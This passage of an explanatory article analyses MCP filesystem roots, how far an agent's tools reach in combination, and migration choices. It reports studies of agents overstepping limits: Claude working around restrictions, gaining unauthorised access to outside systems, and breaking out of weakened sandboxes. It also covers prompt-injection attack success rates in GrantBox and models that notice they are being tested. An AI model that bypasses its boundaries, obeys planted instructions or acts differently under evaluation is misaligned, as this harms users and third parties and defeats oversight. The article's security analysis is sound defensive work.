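- *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016) used observations of more than 200 people and a survey of 249. Some written answers suggested compensation. But one participant felt that antivirus software was necessary because their work took them to websites they didn't fully trust, so the risky browsing may have come first.
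- Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than nonusers to report a security incident in the past year, even after statistical corrections. This is consistent with compensation, but the software may also have alerted its users to incidents that other people missed.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers who use coding agents, is closer to Ana's situation. Of these developers, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who did had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review compared with those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents.

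This result doesn't fit a simple theory of risk compensation, in which people who see more danger are more careful. It doesn't refute the theory, because careless approval may have caused some of the incidents the developers knew about. The result is also a problem for the maintainers' defence, which assumes that users understand that roots are advisory. Users may understand this and still approve calls without reading them.

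Ana's editor can send roots without showing them to her, and she is unlikely to take more risks because of a protection she doesn't know about. False confidence is more likely among developers and administrators who read pages like Adobe's and then choose servers for other people.

The evidence is therefore weak on both sides, but the case that roots prevent accidents is stronger. A server that refuses to overwrite `payroll/salaries.csv` has prevented some damage, whereas the extra risk-taking is only a possibility, and more accurate documentation might reduce it. Developers should keep the path check but stop describing it as protection against the server. Deprecating roots won't solve this problem, because people can wrongly trust a directory named on the command line in the same way.

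## The reach of an agent that has several tools

In the comparison of a path check with a sandbox, Ana's model could reach her files only through the filesystem server. A coding agent (a model together with its tools and the host that runs them) usually has other ways to open files. If one of its tools is a shell, which runs any command the model writes, the agent can read Ana's private key no matter how strictly the filesystem server checks paths.

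### Adding up the tools

An agent's reach is the set of files it can read or change through its tools, used alone or together. It includes at least every file that any one of the tools can read or change by itself.

Suppose Ana's agent has three sources of tools. The filesystem server checks paths correctly against one root, `shop`. She started the Git server with `--repository /home/ana/projects/shop`, which confines it to that repository. The shell runs under her account without a sandbox.

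```text
Reach(filesystem) = files in shop
Reach(git)        = files in the shop repository
Reach(shell)      = every file Ana's account can open

Reach(agent) ⊇ Reach(filesystem) ∪ Reach(git) ∪ Reach(shell)
             = every file Ana's account can open
```

The shell can already reach everything the other two tools can. Even if Ana narrowed the root from `shop` to `docs`, or removed the filesystem server, the agent could still read and change the same files.

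Narrowing a root takes a file out of the agent's reach only if no other tool can access it. The table shows what the agent can read with each root, assuming that Ana has committed `checkout.py` to Git and told Git to ignore `.env`, which contains the database password.

| Root | Other tools | `checkout.py` | `.env` | Private key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shop` | Git server | Yes | Yes | No |
| `docs` | Git server | Yes, through Git | No | No |
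| `shop` | Git server and shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `docs` | Git server and shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the shell, the narrower root protects the password but not the code, because the Git server never requests roots and can return committed versions of `checkout.py`. If the agent also has the shell, it can read both despite the narrower root.

A narrow root has some use even alongside a shell, because the filesystem server still rejects mistaken calls that point outside it. If Ana's editor asks her before every shell command but allows filesystem calls automatically, the root also determines which files the filesystem tools can change without her approval. The agent's reach is no smaller, since she could approve any shell command, but some accidents would now require her approval. How much this helps depends on whether she reads the commands before approving them.

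To reduce the agent's total reach, Ana has to restrict the tool with the widest reach. A sandbox that gave the shell only `shop` and the programs it needs would limit the agent to `shop` among her project files. A sandbox's default settings may not be that strict. Claude Code's shell sandbox, for example, restricts writing much more than reading.

### Tools that reach more together

The union can also understate an agent's reach, because what a tool can open depends on the arguments the model has. Suppose Ana's company stores documents on a server with two tools. `search_documents` returns only titles and identifiers. `open_document` returns a document's contents if given its identifier, a long random string that the model couldn't guess. An auditor who tried each tool alone would find that neither opens any documents, but an agent with both can open every document that the search finds,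 as the developer intended.

The auditor could fix this by testing `open_document` with every existing identifier. That wouldn't be enough if one tool changed the conditions under which another works. The Git server's old `git_init` tool did this by turning a directory into a repository, which let the server's other tools read files there.

Checking tool combinations one by one quickly becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools. Those tools form 7,381 pairs, not counting different call orders or longer sequences. The ordinary requests in their tests needed an average of 5.67 tools from about three servers. A language model wrote those requests, so the averages don't show how people use agents, but they show that a plausible task can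 involve a long chain of tool calls.

It is easier to find an upper limit. For files on Ana's laptop:

```text
union of the tools' reaches ⊆ Reach(agent) ⊆ files the tools' processes can open
```

If Ana runs the shell and all the servers in one container with only `shop` mounted, no combination of their tools can open her key, and nobody has to work out the combinations. This works only if no program outside the container opens files on the agent's behalf. The container also doesn't restrict remote servers, which have their own access to other machines, or code from `shop` that Ana later runs herself.

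### Who sets the limit without roots

The July 2026 revision in Model Context Protocol (2026) and SEP-2577 list tool parameters, resource addresses, server configuration and environment variables as replacements for roots. Before the release, the Agentic AI Foundation shortened this advice to passing paths "as tool parameters or server config instead", which suggests that the two are interchangeable. Both can carry the path of Ana's project, but the choice between them determines which people or programs control it.

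| How the server learns the directory | Who normally chooses it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The host, from the folders Ana opens | During a session |
| Tool parameter | The model | On every call |
| Server configuration | Ana or an administrator | Usually when the server restarts |
| Environment variable | Ana, an administrator or the host that starts the server | When the server restarts |
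| Resource address | Whoever supplies the address | On every request |

With a tool parameter, the model might send this call to a server that searches code:

```json
{
  "name": "search_code",
  "arguments": {
    "directory": "/home/ana/projects/shop",
    "text": "discount"
  }
}
```

The parameter has replaced the root as a source of context about where to search. But the model can put `/home/ana` in that field on the next call. If the server searches whatever directory it receives, only the permissions of its process limit the search.

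The tool could take a `workspace` as well as a `path` and refuse any path outside the workspace, but this would add little protection. It would catch a careless mismatch, such as a `payroll` path in a call that names `shop` as the workspace. But the model fills in both values, so the check wouldn't catch a call where both point to the wrong project, whether the model made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

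Something other than the model has to supply the directory that limits the parameter. The server could check the parameter against a directory in its configuration, or the operating system could block access to anything outside a sandbox. The host could also fill in `workspace` from the folders Ana has open and prevent the model from changing it. That would work much like a root, except that the host would have to know what each server calls the field.

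This makes a careless migration risky. Suppose a developer's server checks every path against the client's roots. If the developer replaces the roots with a `directory` parameter and deletes the check, the tool can reach every file Ana's account can open on her laptop, instead of only those in `shop`. The new interface might look safer in a review because every call now names its directory.

Server configuration and environment variables avoid the problem if the server checks paths against them, because Ana or her administrator sets the values before the model makes any calls. But the agent must also be unable to change the configuration, and an agent with an unrestricted shell can edit Ana's own configuration files.

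A resource address could be `file:///home/ana/projects/shop/checkout.py`. If Ana picked the file from a menu in her editor, the address reflects her decision. If the model wrote the address or copied it from a document, the address limits access no better than a tool parameter does. The server may receive the same text in both cases, so it needs its own rule about which addresses to serve.

The migration notes for mcpkit advise developers to have the application set the limits on its own file access before it creates the server, so that the model doesn't control them. For tools that need the user's own files, the notes suggest a resource or an explicit tool argument, which identifies the file but doesn't settle who decides whether the tool may open it. The Agentic AI Foundation advised developers whose servers depend on roots to plan a broader review of their architecture. That seems right,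 because somebody has to decide who sets the limits before anyone rewrites the code.

### How agents use the access they have

How much a wide reach matters depends partly on how often agents misuse it. Zhang and colleagues built a test environment called GrantBox to measure how often this happens when an outsider plants instructions. It includes servers for the filesystem, Git, email, cloud services and databases, all running in a container that the researchers can reset after each attack.

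A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and wrapped each malicious request in a plausible reason. The researchers then planted the malicious requests in material that the agent read while it worked on an ordinary task. They tested four models in two modes. In the first mode, called ReAct, the agent chooses each tool after seeing the previous result. In plan-and-execute mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts. Each model faced 500 attacks in each mode, without any added defences. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

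| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Deepseek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models, presumably because the agent had chosen its tools before it read the planted text. Zhang and colleagues found that the models were more likely to ask for confirmation when an attack targeted critical systems, and that subtler tampering with a user's work, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks, succeeded most often in most settings.

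The rates probably don't apply to current agents. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper gives no rule for deciding when an attack succeeded. Flagship models did much better in Mellafe Zuvic's tests, though those used different attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, though this compares two models from one company.

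GrantBox also doesn't test whether agents respect file roots. The planted requests used tools the agent already had permission to use, so there was often no boundary to cross. The researchers don't report results for the filesystem server separately or compare different roots. Their results are better evidence for reducing an agent's reach, since an outsider who steers the agent can use whatever its tools allow.

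### What agents do when a limit is in the way

Agents sometimes go past limits without an outsider's influence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own work with Claude. They include running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

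Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks some cases might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network limits. But the company also relies on other safeguards, because ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. It turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

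The cases concern websites and servers rather than directories on a user's laptop, and the published examples don't show how often this happens. Still, a refusal from a filesystem server is also an obstacle to finishing a task. If Ana's agent has an unrestricted shell, it can still reach the file after the refusal, and a persistent model may keep trying. Telling the model to work only in `shop` could prevent some of this, but declaring a root doesn't add that instruction to the prompt.

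A stated limit can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Both evaluations ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the behaviour may be less common in released products. But in both, the intended boundary was narrower than the one the system enforced, as happens when Ana combines a narrow root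 with an unrestricted shell.

Enforced boundaries did better, though not perfectly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent internal evaluations. In those run inside the company's sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models used, but none compromised a system outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its environment through a sandbox flaw, an incident Anthropic rated low severity.

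The most relevant figures come from tests in November 2026, in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. The Mythos 5.2 result may also be relevant to ordinary users, because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

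The drop is large, but some of it could come from models recognising the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits and the sandbox tests are separate, so the 43% can't be used to correct the 3.1%.

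The sandbox tests don't measure whether models respect roots either, because even a sandbox that lets some requests through blocks others, whereas roots are a list of directories that the model may never see. To test roots directly, researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without a declared root, vary whether the prompt mentions the root, leave a shell available, and count the files each agent opens outside the project. No such experiment seems to have been published.
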